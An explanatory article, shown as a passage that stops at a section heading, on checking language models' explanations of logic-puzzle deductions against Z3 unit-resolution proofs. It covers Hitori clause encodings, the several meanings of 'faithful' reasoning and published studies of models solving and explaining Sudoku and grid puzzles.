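# Checking language models' explanations of logic-puzzle deductions against solver proofs

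## Logic puzzles, unit-resolution proofs and the meanings of "faithful"

Newspapers and puzzle magazines print logic puzzles that have exactly one solution, which a reader can deduce one grid cell at a time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often state one of these deductions correctly and will give reasons for it on request. However, those reasons may be flawed even when the deduction is correct. For example, a model may correctly state that a cell must stay white but cite an irrelevant rule or omit the fact that the deduction depends on.

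Checking the answer will not catch this, since the answer is right, but automated solvers can be used to check the reasons. Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research, checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If they cannot, it can produce a proof in small mechanical steps. Such a proof of a single puzzle deduction can serve as a reference proof for checking the model's justification sentence by sentence. Most of the direct evidence on how well this works comes from one small study, *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025), by Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues, in which a language model translated Z3's proofs of individual deductions into English.

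### Hitori as a set of clauses

Hitori is a shading puzzle that the Japanese publisher Nikoli made popular. The player gets a rectangular grid with a symbol, usually a number, in every cell, and shades some of the cells until three conditions hold:

- Uniqueness: no number appears more than once unshaded in any row or column.
- Separation: no two shaded cells share an edge, though they may touch at a corner.
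- Connection: the unshaded cells form a single region, joined edge to edge.

Pacheco and colleagues encode the puzzle for a solver by giving each cell a yes-or-no variable, written as c followed by the cell's row and column. The variable is true when the cell is *unshaded*, so c01_04 means "the cell in row 1, column 4 is unshaded". This is easy to read backwards, because the player's job is to shade cells. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as c01_04 or ¬c01_04 ("that cell is shaded"). A clause is a statement that at least one of several literals is true, written with ∨ ("or") between them.

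Two of the three rules translate easily into clauses. For every pair of equal numbers in the same row or column, uniqueness gives the clause ¬c ∨ ¬c′, meaning that at least one of the two cells is shaded. For every pair of neighbouring cells, separation gives c ∨ c′, meaning that at least one of them is unshaded. A 5×5 grid has 40 pairs of neighbours and therefore 40 separation clauses, whatever numbers it contains. The numbers determine which pairs of cells get a uniqueness clause, and the solver doesn't need them after that.

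Connection concerns the whole grid at once and doesn't reduce to statements about pairs, so encoding it takes extra variables and produces long, unwieldy proofs. Pacheco and colleagues mostly use pictures to explain deductions that rely on it. The proofs that a reader can follow line by line come from uniqueness and separation.

A set of clauses is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A Hitori grid has a solution exactly when its full set of clauses is satisfiable. An indirect but very general way to prove that a cell must be unshaded is to add the claim that it is shaded to the puzzle's clauses and show that the enlarged set is unsatisfiable. A proof that derives a contradiction from the opposite of its goal is called a refutation.

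### One deduction in full

The solver's proofs use one rule of inference, resolution. It applies to two clauses when one contains a variable v and the other contains ¬v. One of these two literals must be false, so something else in its clause must be true. Resolution therefore removes v and ¬v and merges what remains into a new clause. For example, (v ∨ x) and (¬v ∨ y) give (x ∨ y).

Unit resolution is the special case of resolution in which one of the two clauses is a single literal. It removes the negation of that literal from the other clause. For example, resolving ¬b with (a ∨ b) leaves a. Resolving c with ¬c leaves the empty clause, which cannot be true because it has no literals. Deriving this contradiction completes a refutation.

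Suppose now that a row contains the numbers 3 5 3 in consecutive cells. Let a, b and c be the variables of the three cells from left to right, each of them true when its cell is unshaded. The rules give three clauses:

- (a ∨ b), by separation, because the left 3 and the 5 share an edge
- (b ∨ c), by separation, because the 5 and the right 3 share an edge
- (¬a ∨ ¬c), by uniqueness, because the two 3s stand in the same row

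The goal is b, that the 5 stays unshaded. The refutation runs as follows.

1. Assume ¬b: the 5 is shaded.
2. From ¬b and (a ∨ b), derive a: the left 3 is unshaded.
3. From ¬b and (b ∨ c), derive c: the right 3 is unshaded.
4. From a and (¬a ∨ ¬c), derive ¬c: the right 3 is shaded.
5. From c and ¬c, derive the empty clause.

The assumption leads to a contradiction, so b is true. In ordinary English, if the 5 were shaded, both 3s would have to stay white, and a row cannot hold two white 3s.

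Pacheco and colleagues call this pattern, which Hitori players know well, the sandwich lemma. They give it to the solver as a fact for every cell where it applies. Adding these facts shortens the proofs but leaves less in them to check an explanation against. For a sandwiched cell, Z3's entire proof is a single literal, c01_04 in one of their examples, with no steps to compare with the explanation.

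### Reading a Z3 proof

Z3 writes its proofs in a format that its designers, Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner, described in a 2008 paper. More compact formats exist, but they suit machines that check proofs, and Pacheco and colleagues chose Z3's because people can read it. A proof is one nested expression. Each layer opens with the name of a rule, continues with proofs of whatever the rule needs, and ends with the conclusion. Here is their complete proof that the cell in row 2, column 5 of a small puzzle is unshaded:

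```
(unit-resolution (asserted (or c01_05 c02_05))
                 (asserted (not c01_05))
                 c02_05)
```

Unit resolution derives c02_05, meaning that the cell in row 2, column 5 is unshaded, from two inputs. The first is the clause "c01_05 or c02_05", which is the separation rule for two cells that share an edge. The second is "not c01_05", meaning that the cell above is shaded, which an earlier deduction had already settled. Resolving the two removes c01_05 from the clause and leaves c02_05.

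Longer proofs use "let", which gives a name to a piece of the proof so that a later line can refer to it. In the same notation the refutation for the row 3 5 3 would look like this:

```
(let ((a!1 (unit-resolution (asserted (or a b)) (asserted (not b)) a))
      (a!2 (unit-resolution (asserted (or b c)) (asserted (not b)) c)))
  (unit-resolution (asserted (or (not a) (not c))) a!1 a!2 false))
```

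The label a!1 names the derivation of a, and a!2 names the derivation of c. The last line resolves both with the uniqueness clause to derive "false", Z3's name for the contradiction. This takes one step where the numbered version took two, because Z3's unit-resolution rule can remove several literals at once. Anyone comparing an explanation with a proof step by step therefore has to decide first what counts as one step.

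Z3 uses "asserted" for several kinds of statement. In the "let" example it introduces rules of the puzzle, such as (or a b), and also the assumption (not b), which is made only for the sake of argument and turns out to be false. In the row 2, column 5 example it introduces an earlier result. Z3 does have a separate hypothesis rule for temporary assumptions. *Proof Reconstruction for Z3 in Isabelle/HOL* explains that "asserted" may introduce only statements that the user gave the solver at the outset, while the hypothesis rule may introduce anything, provided that the proof discharges it later. But the Hitori tool gives Z3 the negated goal at the outset, along with the rules, so the negated goal is also marked "asserted". A reader cannot tell from the proof alone which of its starting points are rules of Hitori, which are cells already settled, and which is the assumption to be refuted. Pacheco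 and colleagues therefore supply the language model with a separate list that gives the reason for each rule clause, together with the cells settled so far.

### Why unit resolution is readable, and where it fails

Every step in the 3 5 3 proof produces a fact about one cell, which a person could mark on the grid in pencil. General resolution can also produce statements that link several cells without settling any of them. For example, from (a ∨ b) and (¬a ∨ ¬c) it derives (b ∨ ¬c), "the 5 is unshaded or the right 3 is shaded", which is correct but gives the person nothing to mark. Most readers will lose track after a few such steps in a row.

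The price of readability is that unit resolution is incomplete: some sets of clauses are contradictory, and it cannot show that they are. The standard example has four clauses and only two variables:

(a ∨ b), (a ∨ ¬b), (¬a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ ¬b)

Each of the four ways to make a and b true or false violates exactly one of the four clauses, so nothing satisfies them all. Unit resolution cannot show this, because it needs a clause with a single literal and every clause here has two. General resolution can, because the first pair of clauses gives a and the second pair gives ¬a, which contradict each other. A person would more likely argue by cases, supposing first that a is true and then that it is false, and reaching a contradiction both times.

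Hitori deductions mostly avoid the difficulty, for a reason that Pacheco and colleagues explain. The refutation for a single cell always starts with a lone literal, the negated goal. Resolving a lone literal against a two-literal clause leaves another lone literal, which can be resolved against the next clause. An older theorem about proofs in which each step builds on the previous one guarantees that such a chain will reach the contradiction if there is one. The guarantee requires the starting assumption to be essential to the contradiction, which it is in a well-made puzzle because the puzzle's own clauses have a solution and so cannot contradict one another. In the example with four clauses, adding ¬a lets unit resolution derive b from the first clause and ¬b from the second, which is a contradiction.

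The argument covers only two-literal clauses. Pacheco and colleagues also use clauses that require every cell to have at least one unshaded neighbour, a consequence of the rules that they use in place of part of the connection rule. These clauses have up to four literals, so the argument no longer guarantees that unit resolution is enough, though it was enough for the puzzles they tried.

### Five questions about an explanation step

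A model's justification of a deduction consists of explanation steps. Each step makes one claim and names rules, clues or earlier results as reasons for it, which are its cited premises. Calling a step "correct" is vague, because at least five different things about it can be right or wrong. The row 3 5 3 is enough to show how they differ.

*Is the claim consistent with what came before?* Suppose a model opens with "the left 3 is shaded". Nothing accepted so far contradicts this, so the claim is consistent. It may well be false, because the three clauses also allow the right 3 to be the shaded one, and the rest of the grid may require that. Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the checker in *SymStep* around this property, and they acknowledge that a fabricated claim passes if it contradicts nothing accepted earlier.

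*Does the puzzle entail the claim?* It does if the claim must be true given all the rules and clues. A solver can test this by adding the claim's negation to the full set of clauses and looking for a contradiction. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a step valid if it passes this test and the puzzle and the claim are satisfiable together. The second condition is needed because anything follows from contradictory premises. In practice, entailment is easy to confuse with consistency, which only requires that the facts don't rule the claim out. *VeriCoT* (2025), a system for checking models' written reasoning, uses Z3 to sort each step by whether the established facts imply it or are merely consistent with it.

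Entailment is a weak test of reasoning when a puzzle has only one solution, because the puzzle entails every statement that is true in that solution. A true claim about a cell passes whether the model deduced it, guessed it or copied it from an answer key.

A step has local support if its claim follows from its cited premises alone. The step "the 5 is unshaded, because two shaded cells cannot share an edge" lacks local support. The puzzle entails the claim, and the separation rule is part of the argument, but that rule alone allows the 5 to be shaded if both 3s are left white. The step also needs to cite the uniqueness rule.

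Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, measured how often this happens in arguments that people wrote. They used P-FOLIO, a collection of short logic problems in English in which annotators recorded each step of a derivation and the premises behind it, and had Z3 check whether those premises sufficed. The recorded premises were insufficient in 230 steps, but in 191 of these the claim did follow from the problem's complete set of premises. The annotators had mostly reached sound conclusions but recorded incomplete or mismatched grounds for them. Ansari and Liza attributed 21 of the other 39 failures to mistakes in human reasoning and the rest to faulty translation into logic or faulty annotation. Because the study covered people working on word problems, its rate can't be applied to models' explanations of Hitori puzzles. It does show that the choice of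 test matters, since a checker that tested only for entailment would have accepted more than four-fifths of the steps that failed on local support.

Checking for local support can also miss errors, because it doesn't test the premises. In "The left 3 is shaded, so the cell above it is unshaded", the conclusion follows from the separation rule and the premise. If that premise is false, the conclusion may be false too. A checker meant to verify both the argument and the truth of its claims has to establish the premises separately.

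*Does the step agree with the reference proof?* A step agrees if it uses the same premises and intermediate results as the solver did. The row 3 5 3 gives some reason for caution about this test, because the same deduction can be proved in more than one way. The refutation above shows that shading the 5 would leave both 3s white, which breaks uniqueness. Another proof also starts by supposing the 5 is shaded, which makes the left 3 white. Uniqueness then requires the right 3 to be shaded, but the right 3 touches the 5, which breaks separation. This proof uses the same three clauses and every step in it is a unit resolution, but it has the right 3 shaded instead of white and ends by breaking a different rule.

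Another argument needs no assumption. Uniqueness requires one of the 3s to be shaded, and whichever it is, the 5 beside it must be white. Pacheco and colleagues justify the sandwich lemma this way for human readers, though the argument isn't a unit-resolution proof. So a step that departs from the reference proof is worth inspecting, but the departure is poor evidence of a mistake until someone has checked the step for local support.

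An explanation is causally faithful if the stated reasons produced the answer. This meaning concerns the model, while the other four concern the puzzle and the text. A model that saw the 3 5 3 pattern many times in training might settle on "unshaded" immediately and compose the refutation afterwards. Every sentence of the refutation could be consistent, entailed and locally supported, and could match Z3's proof line for line, without being the reason for the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from arithmetic in which a model described adding two numbers digit by digit with a carry, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had also used something like a lookup table. A proof checker would not have detected this omission, because the carrying method is valid.

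Conversely, a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately is causally faithful but logically wrong. Z3 cannot detect either situation, because it receives formulas and has no access to the computation that produced them. Detecting them takes experiments on the model, such as altering a stated reason to see whether the answer changes. In the Hitori study, the question of whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer hardly arises in its usual form, since the prompt told the model whether the cell was shaded and asked only for an explanation.

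### One word for several properties

Researchers use "faithful" for several of these properties, and sometimes for two of them at once. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, note that the field has no consensus on what the word means and give two definitions. They train small models on sums such as 2 × 9 − 19, which should pass through the single intermediate line 18 − 19 before the result. Under the first definition, a model's reasoning is faithful if its written lines match the correct ones. This is agreement with a reference, and each sum has only one reference. Under the second, the result must depend on the intermediate line, so that replacing the line with a different one changes the result accordingly. They prefer the second definition because a model can write all the correct lines without using them to get its answer,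 and the first definition would still count its reasoning as faithful.

Other papers use "faithful" in a purely logical sense. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' reasoning, has its graders mark a step as unfaithful if it does not logically follow from the steps before it. The instructions say that a good step "causally follows", but they define this as being a direct logical consequence, so "causal" does not refer to what happened inside the model. *FaithRL* (2026), a training method, counts a step as faithful if the documents supplied with the question support it, which is close to local support. Ansari and Liza call a logical formula faithful if it captures the meaning of the English sentence it translates.

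Other definitions combine logical and causal requirements. *RFEval* (2026) requires both that a model's text be consistent from reasoning to answer and that the reasoning influence the answer. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, tried to meet both requirements by design, using one model to select premises and another to draw the inference so that the computation would follow the order of the argument. Barez and colleagues define faithfulness causally, as a correct simplified account of the computation behind the answer, but include logical soundness among its four criteria. They say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call all four criteria jointly necessary. These statements contradict each other, and the first seems better, because if an accurate report of a bad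 inference counts as unfaithful, the word no longer distinguishes a model that reasons badly from one that misreports its reasoning.

Confusion over what "faithful" means also affects the reported rates. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) ran three automatic classifiers over the same 10,276 pieces of model reasoning, all meant to apply one shared criterion of faithfulness. The overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and some models ranked differently depending on the classifier. The paper compares an earlier figure of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with its own figures of 74.8% and 94.8%, from two different classifiers, and concludes that the three do not contradict one another because they measure different things.

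## Rating explanations without a proof: the 6×6 Sudoku study

Before its Hitori study, the same group asked people who knew Sudoku to judge how well a language model explained its deductions. In *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language*, Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) had five models solve 6×6 puzzles, and three raters judged the explanations given by the best of the five. The group used Z3 to make the puzzles but not to check the explanations.

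### How Z3 guarantees a single solution

In a 6×6 Sudoku, each digit from 1 to 6 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 2×3 box. The puzzle comes with some digits, called givens, already filled in. To make a puzzle, the generator places 11 digits at random, trying again until Z3 confirms that the grid can be completed. It then removes digits from a completed grid one at a time, in random order, for as long as the puzzle keeps a single solution.

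Suppose the generator tries to remove a 4. It replaces the constraint "this cell is 4" with "this cell is not 4", keeps the other givens, and uses Z3 to search for a solution. If there is none, the other givens already force the 4, so the generator can remove it. If there is one, removing the 4 would give the puzzle a second solution, so the generator keeps it. Testing this one cell is enough because the puzzle had only one solution before the removal, so any new solution must have a different digit in that cell.

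This is the same kind of refutation as in Hitori. Each successful removal shows that the remaining givens entail a particular digit. The generator needs only Z3's result, satisfiable or unsatisfiable, but Z3 could also have produced a proof, which would have been a reference proof for one Sudoku deduction.

The resulting 2,293 puzzles each have one solution and no redundant given, so an explanation of the whole solution that never uses one of the givens has a gap somewhere. If the other givens were enough to solve the puzzle, the generator would have removed that one.

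Most of the puzzles are easy. About 73% need only the technique of finding a digit that fits in just one cell of a box, and another 20% need the same technique for rows or columns. Only 1.5% are in the hardest class, "diabolical", which requires long chains of if-then reasoning.

### Solving and explaining

Of the four open models that Maiya and colleagues tested, the best two, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B, each solved only one of 2,293 puzzles. Gemma got about half the cells right, but that figure includes the givens, which it only had to copy. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 59 of a random sample of 100. The paper's introduction gives its success rate as 65%, but that is the rate for the 20 puzzles in the explanation survey.

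Those 20 puzzles included a larger share of hard ones than the full set. o1-preview solved 13 of them, including all the easy and medium ones but only 40% of the diabolical ones. Its perfect score on the easier puzzles was probably luck. A random sample of 100 puzzles from the full set would contain about 93 easy or medium ones, and o1-preview failed 41 of the 100 it was given, so it must have failed many easier ones too.

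The raters were a faculty member and two graduate students, all connected to the project. Two of them judged each explanation, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to three questions. That gave 40 answers per question and 120 in all.

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation justify the solution? | 5% | 52.5% | 42.5% | 0.6 |
| Is it easy to follow and detailed? | 7.5% | 32.5% | 60% | 0.4 |
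| Does it help a reader understand Sudoku strategies? | 2.5% | 52.5% | 45% | 0.6 |

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighted kappa treats "yes" versus "no" as a bigger disagreement than "yes" versus "maybe". The raters agreed moderately well, and least about clarity. In their comments, they complained that the explanations seldom gave a reason why a digit belonged in its cell, misused basic Sudoku terms and followed no systematic order.

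Two of the 40 answers on justification were "yes". The 13 correct solutions account for 26 of the 40 answers, so at least 24 of those 26 were "maybe" or "no". This means o1-preview often found the right grid without giving reasons that the raters fully accepted.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the model. In the only prompt they print, Maiya and colleagues tell the model to provide "the completed 6×6 grid only", so a reader cannot tell how they asked for explanations, or whether they asked for a reason for every digit. A model told to give only the grid may well justify less than it could.

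### What a rating of the whole explanation misses

Suppose a Sudoku row still lacks a 4 and a 6, and there is already a 6 in the column of the left empty cell, so that cell must be 4. One explanation might read "the row lacks 4 and 6, so the left cell is 4". Everything in it is true, but it omits the 6 in the column, without which the two digits could go in either order. Another might read "the row lacks 4 and 6, and the left cell's box already has a 6, so the left cell is 4", when there is no 6 in that box. A rater could answer "no" to both, and those answers would not show whether an explanation had left out a reason or given a false one.

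The rating also wouldn't show where the fault was. An explanation with one bad step among twenty good ones could get the same "maybe" as one that was vague from start to finish. More than half the answers on justification were "maybe" and so have this problem.

The "no" answers are ambiguous too, because o1-preview got seven of the 20 grids wrong, and no explanation can justify a wrong grid. Maiya and colleagues do not report ratings separately for right and wrong grids, but the seven wrong grids received 14 answers, so they could have caused up to 14 of the 17 "no" answers on justification. If so, 21 of the 26 answers for the correct grids were "maybe", which is still a poor result.

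### Grading each sentence against the answer

A year earlier, Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024) had graded reasoning one sentence at a time in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*. They used logic-grid puzzles, in which the player matches items from several lists, such as four dieters, four diets and four amounts of weight lost. The best of the five models they tested, GPT-4, solved only 14 of the 274 puzzles (5.1%).

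Annotators divided each model's reasoning into sentences and each sentence into a premise and a conclusion. They then gave every sentence one of five labels. Four of these cover the combinations of a right or wrong premise with a right or wrong conclusion, and the fifth is for sentences that draw no conclusion, such as a restated clue. When something was wrong, they chose among nine more specific errors:

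| Source of the fault | Error types |
|---|---|
| Premise taken from the clues | Hallucination (a distorted or invented clue); incomplete information (a correct clue that isn't enough for the conclusion); assumption |
| Premise the model derived | Error propagation (an earlier wrong conclusion); incomplete information; wrong assumption |
| Conclusion | Wrong reasoning; error propagation; wrong elimination (failing to rule out the right options) |

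Tyagi and colleagues built this list from batches of 30 solutions and stopped at 150, when no new kind of error appeared. GPT-4o, given the correct answers, then applied the list to all 1,370 solutions. On a sample of 20 solutions, its labels matched the human labels for about 86% of the steps.

Most sentences contained no error, partly because many only repeated the clues. More than 55% of the sentences from Google's Gemini-Pro drew no conclusion. When models made mistakes, they most often started from a correct premise but reasoned or eliminated possibilities incorrectly. The mistakes tended to come in the second half of a solution, so a mostly correct text could end in a wrong answer. GPT-4 averaged 0.59 out of 1 on a separate score, based on the share of correct pairings asserted at each step, even though it almost never solved the puzzles.

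This method locates faulty sentences, which the Sudoku survey could not do. However, under its guidelines, annotators mark a premise or conclusion wrong only if it contradicts the correct solution. This tests whether each statement is entailed, but not whether the premise supports the conclusion. Two true but unrelated statements joined by "so" would pass as a correct premise and a correct conclusion.

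A worked example in the paper shows the difficulty. Raymond, Stuart, Tom and Wesley lost 3, 5, 7 and 9 pounds in some order. GPT-4's explanation was that Wesley lost 5, Stuart lost 7 and the vegan dieter lost 3, so Tom, as the only person left, lost 9. Tom did lose 9 pounds, but Raymond's loss was also unsettled, and the cited facts would allow Raymond to have lost 9 and Tom 3. Another clue rules this out: the gluten-free dieter lost 2 pounds more than Raymond, so if Raymond had lost 9, someone would have lost 11.

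The conclusion therefore follows from the puzzle, but not from the three facts cited for it. The annotators had to find this gap themselves, and they labelled the sentence as having a wrong premise because of incomplete information. The label is sensible, but their guideline doesn't allow it, since none of the cited facts contradicts the solution.

One label per sentence can also be too coarse. The last sentence of the same example repeats the wrong diets for Wesley and Tom, then correctly identifies Raymond as the vegan. The annotators marked both its premise and its conclusion as wrong.

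*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver more directly in judging a model's reasoning. The model reads a story with a list of conditions and decides whether they can all be true together. If they cannot, the solver supplies a minimal set of clauses that contradict one another, and GPT-4o judges the model's reasoning against that set. For the Hitori row 3 5 3, the set would contain the three rule clauses and the assumption that the 5 is shaded. It would show which premises lead to the contradiction but none of the steps in between, so GPT-4o still has to decide whether each inference is sound.

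### Puzzle solving in 2026

Models now solve far harder puzzles than the ones o1-preview failed to solve. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) tested several models on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of 9×9 puzzles that need long chains of deduction. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each failed all 200 puzzles they were given. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of a set of 50, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44%. Some of the remaining failures were due to the limit on output length, which Claude Opus 5.5 reached in 14 of its 23 failures.

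Snowflake Sudoku is a closer comparison with the 6×6 study. It also uses six digits, but its cells form a snowflake pattern. Davis and colleagues kept only puzzles that a simple solver could not finish without guessing. The same three October models solved between 96% and 100% of them.

Other tests leave more room for improvement:

- *Many kinds of puzzle.* *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) covers 20 varieties. The best of 51 models, GPT-5.2, solved 56% of the 300 puzzles when it could work in repeated attempts, and no model solved 49% of them.
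- *Increasing difficulty.* Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 kinds of grid puzzle. It solved 84% at the lowest of four difficulty levels and 6% at the highest.
- *Puzzles given as images.* GPT-5.5 solved 22.5% of 200 ordinary Sudokus in a study by Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026), *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*. This rose to 36.5% when a solver pointed out which digits were inconsistent. The model had to read the grid from a picture, so some of its errors may have nothing to do with logic.

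Small open models still struggle with large logic-grid puzzles, as Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) found in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 98% of the smallest puzzles in a standard collection and none of the largest. When the model only translated the clues for a solver, the two together solved 97% of the smallest and 52% of the largest. The solver made the deductions, so the improvement is not evidence that the model reasons or explains better.

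Explanations have received much less attention. Davis and colleagues instructed their models to return only the completed grid, so there were no explanations to rate. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* can check the board after every move, but this doesn't detect faulty reasoning behind a correct move.

The closest work to a new measurement is by Berdoz and colleagues, who split the reasoning of open models into individual claims. A program checks the claims it can verify against the puzzle, while a language model identifies which earlier claims each claim depends on. They found that when a model's reasoning was more concentrated on the claims leading to its solution, more of its claims were correct and its first error came later. But they studied the text models produce while solving, which isn't written to help anyone else follow the deduction.

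No published study appears to have repeated the Sudoku survey with a 2026 model, so it is unknown whether explanations have improved as much as solving has. Pacheco and colleagues collected expert ratings again, this time for Hitori, but the model that wrote those explanations was given a solver's proof.

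## Giving the model a Z3 proof for each deduction: the Hitori study

In the Hitori study, Pacheco and colleagues used Z3 to make the deductions, so the language model only had to turn each proof into English. It didn't have to find the solution and the reasons for it, as the model in the Sudoku study did. The proofs have to be short enough to explain, and much of the paper is about how to get such proofs.

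### The connection rule needs extra variables

Connection is harder to encode than the other two rules because the path between two unshaded cells can be any length. Pacheco and colleagues have the solver build a spanning tree, a network of links that joins all the unshaded cells without forming a loop. One unshaded cell is the root, and every other unshaded cell must point to an unshaded neighbour. If the pointers never form a loop, every chain of pointers ends at the root, so all the unshaded cells are connected.

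Pacheco and colleagues rule out loops with a trick that Brock-Nannestad published in 2018. Numbering the cells and making each one point to a smaller number would also work, but it is inefficient. Any closed loop on a grid contains an odd number of turns that go from up to right or from right to up. For example, a clockwise walk around a square has one, at the top left corner. The encoding gives each cell a yes-or-no variable whose value must flip at these turns and stay the same everywhere else. Around a loop, the value would flip an odd number of times and end up the opposite of what it was at the start, which is impossible.

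Each cell has four variables for the pointer and one for the turns. Another variable chooses the root, which can always be one of the first two cells in the top row because two neighbours can't both be shaded. A 5×5 grid has 151 variables, of which only 25 describe the shading.

Proofs with these variables are long because the solver has to show that no arrangement of pointers works. Consider a cell from the paper's main example, a 5×5 puzzle in which the centre cell is already known to be shaded. Suppose that the cell in row 2, column 1 is shaded too. The cell below it is then unshaded and contains a 4, so the other 4 in that column, in the bottom left corner, must be shaded. The cell to the right of that corner is then unshaded and contains a 2, so the other 2 in the bottom row, in the bottom right corner, must be shaded. Similar steps force two more shaded cells:

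```
.  .  .  .  .
#  .  .  .  .
.  .  #  .  .
.  #  o  #  .
#  o  o  o  #
```

Here # marks a shaded cell, and a dot marks a cell that doesn't matter to the argument. The four unshaded cells marked o are cut off from the rest of the grid, which breaks the connection rule, so the cell in row 2, column 1 must be unshaded.

A person can see this at a glance, but a proof with pointers has to go through cases. Three of the four trapped cells have only one unshaded neighbour, the fourth trapped cell in the middle of the bottom row, so all three must point to it. The middle cell must point to one of the three, which points back, and the encoding forbids two cells from pointing at each other. This region of four cells needs three cases, and larger regions can need many more, so Pacheco and colleagues show a picture for deductions like this one.

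### Lemmas that avoid the extra variables

Some deductions need only a simple consequence of the connection rule: in any grid of four or more cells, every cell has at least one unshaded neighbour. A shaded cell has one because of the separation rule, and an unshaded cell needs one to connect it to the other unshaded cells. Pacheco and colleagues call this the Unshaded Neighbor lemma and add it as one clause per cell, with two literals for a corner, three for an edge and four elsewhere. The clauses use only the shading variables and handle a large fraction of the deductions that involve connection.

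As with the sandwich lemma, the solver takes these clauses as given. A proof can use the lemma but doesn't show why it is true, so it can't be used to check a model's explanation of why a cell needs an unshaded neighbour.

Pacheco and colleagues rejected a shortcut based on Donald Knuth's observation that if a puzzle has a unique solution, any number that appears only once in its row and column must be unshaded. The shortcut assumes that the solution is unique, which is part of what the explanation is supposed to establish. The researchers also found that knowing these cells are unshaded leads to no further deductions.

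### Proving one cell at a time

After finding a solution, the solver can check that it is the only one by adding a clause requiring at least one cell to differ. If the constraints are then unsatisfiable, the solution is unique, and the proof of unsatisfiability in principle explains the whole puzzle. For the 5×5 example, that proof is 82,438 characters long.

The proof is long partly because the added clause has a literal for every cell, so it doesn't immediately settle any of them. The solver has to try values and backtrack, and the proof records the resulting cases. The connection rule adds further cases for the pointers.

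Pacheco and colleagues avoid both problems by proving one cell at a time, which they call proof staging. They first solve the puzzle with all the constraints. They then work with only the "weak" constraints, which are the clauses for uniqueness, separation and the two lemmas. The procedure is:

1. For every cell not yet explained, add the opposite of its value in the solution to the weak constraints and search for a refutation.
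2. If any cells have a refutation, choose the one whose refutation is shortest and give it to the language model to explain.
3. If no cell has one, explain a cell with a picture.
4. Add the explained cell's value to the constraints as a fact, and return to step 1 until every cell has been explained.

The fourth step keeps later proofs short. Once a cell is known to be shaded, for example, a single step proves that its neighbour is unshaded. The proofs have to be regenerated after each new fact because a cell that had a long proof, or none, may now have a short one. On a 25×25 grid this could take up to 195,625 searches, but each is easy because the weak constraints are only a fraction of the full set.

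The first step negates the goal, which gives a single literal, so unit resolution is enough to handle the two-literal clauses. The neighbour clauses can be longer, but once all but one of a cell's neighbours are known to be shaded, unit resolution can derive that the last one is unshaded. The proof might need to consider cases only if two neighbours were still undecided, which never happened in the puzzles they tried.

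When a cell has no weak proof, the program still assumes the opposite of its value and uses the solver to find which other cells are then forced. If the forced cells split the grid, as in the diagram, the explanation is complete. If not, the program looks for cells whose shading would split the grid, adds the requirement that they stay unshaded, and checks for a contradiction again. This was enough for every puzzle they tried, and they suspect that any puzzle needing more would be unsuitable for people.

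The pictures show that the grid is split but not why the cells that split it are shaded. A reader of the diagram still has to work out the deductions from the 4s and the 2s. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures are not always self-evident. These cells also have no resolution proof to use as a reference proof.

### What staging does to proof length

The collection contains 107 puzzles, and the paper gives statistics for 13 of the more challenging ones. The table below covers five of these, with all lengths in characters. The total for the 25×25 puzzle comes from the paper, and the other totals are the average length multiplied by the number of cells with a resolution proof.

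| Grid | Cells explained by picture | Longest staged proof | All staged proofs together | Single proof of uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 5 | 518 | about 3,184 | 82,438 |
| 8×4 | 0 | 518 | about 5,595 | 3,834 |
| 10×10 (puzzle 105) | 4 | 549 | about 11,740 | 28,086 |
| 10×10 (puzzle 65) | 4 | 549 | about 15,750 | 874,386 |
| 25×25 | 7 | 188 | 63,121 | 4,091,665 |

For the 25×25 puzzle, the 618 staged proofs together are about 65 times shorter than the single proof. But this comparison favors staging, because the single proof has to handle connection in full, while the staged total counts pictures as zero characters. Pacheco and colleagues say that the seven connection deductions are enough to make the single proof useless as an explanation.

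The 8×4 puzzle needs no pictures, and its staged proofs are longer in total than the single proof, so staging doesn't always reduce the amount of text. It more dependably limits each proof to one cell and keeps it short, at most 777 characters in any of the 13 puzzles.

A proof's length in characters is only a rough measure of how much reasoning it contains. In the printed examples, a one-step proof that a cell is unshaded takes about 80 characters, while a proof that a cell is shaded takes about 150. Both need only one rule clause and one settled cell, but Z3 writes the second as a refutation with an explicit contradiction. If the program ranks proofs by character count, it will tend to explain unshaded cells first for a reason unrelated to difficulty.

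Pacheco and colleagues also expect proof size to match the size and clarity of the explanations people would give. They say the staged proofs are structured like human explanations, but they didn't collect any human explanations for comparison. Some evidence against this expectation comes from Nonograms, puzzles in which numbers along the edges give the lengths of the runs of filled cells. *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty* (2026), an exploratory study, found that solver metrics largely failed to match how people experienced and solved the puzzles. Hitori may be different, but a short proof isn't necessarily easy to follow.

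### What the model was given

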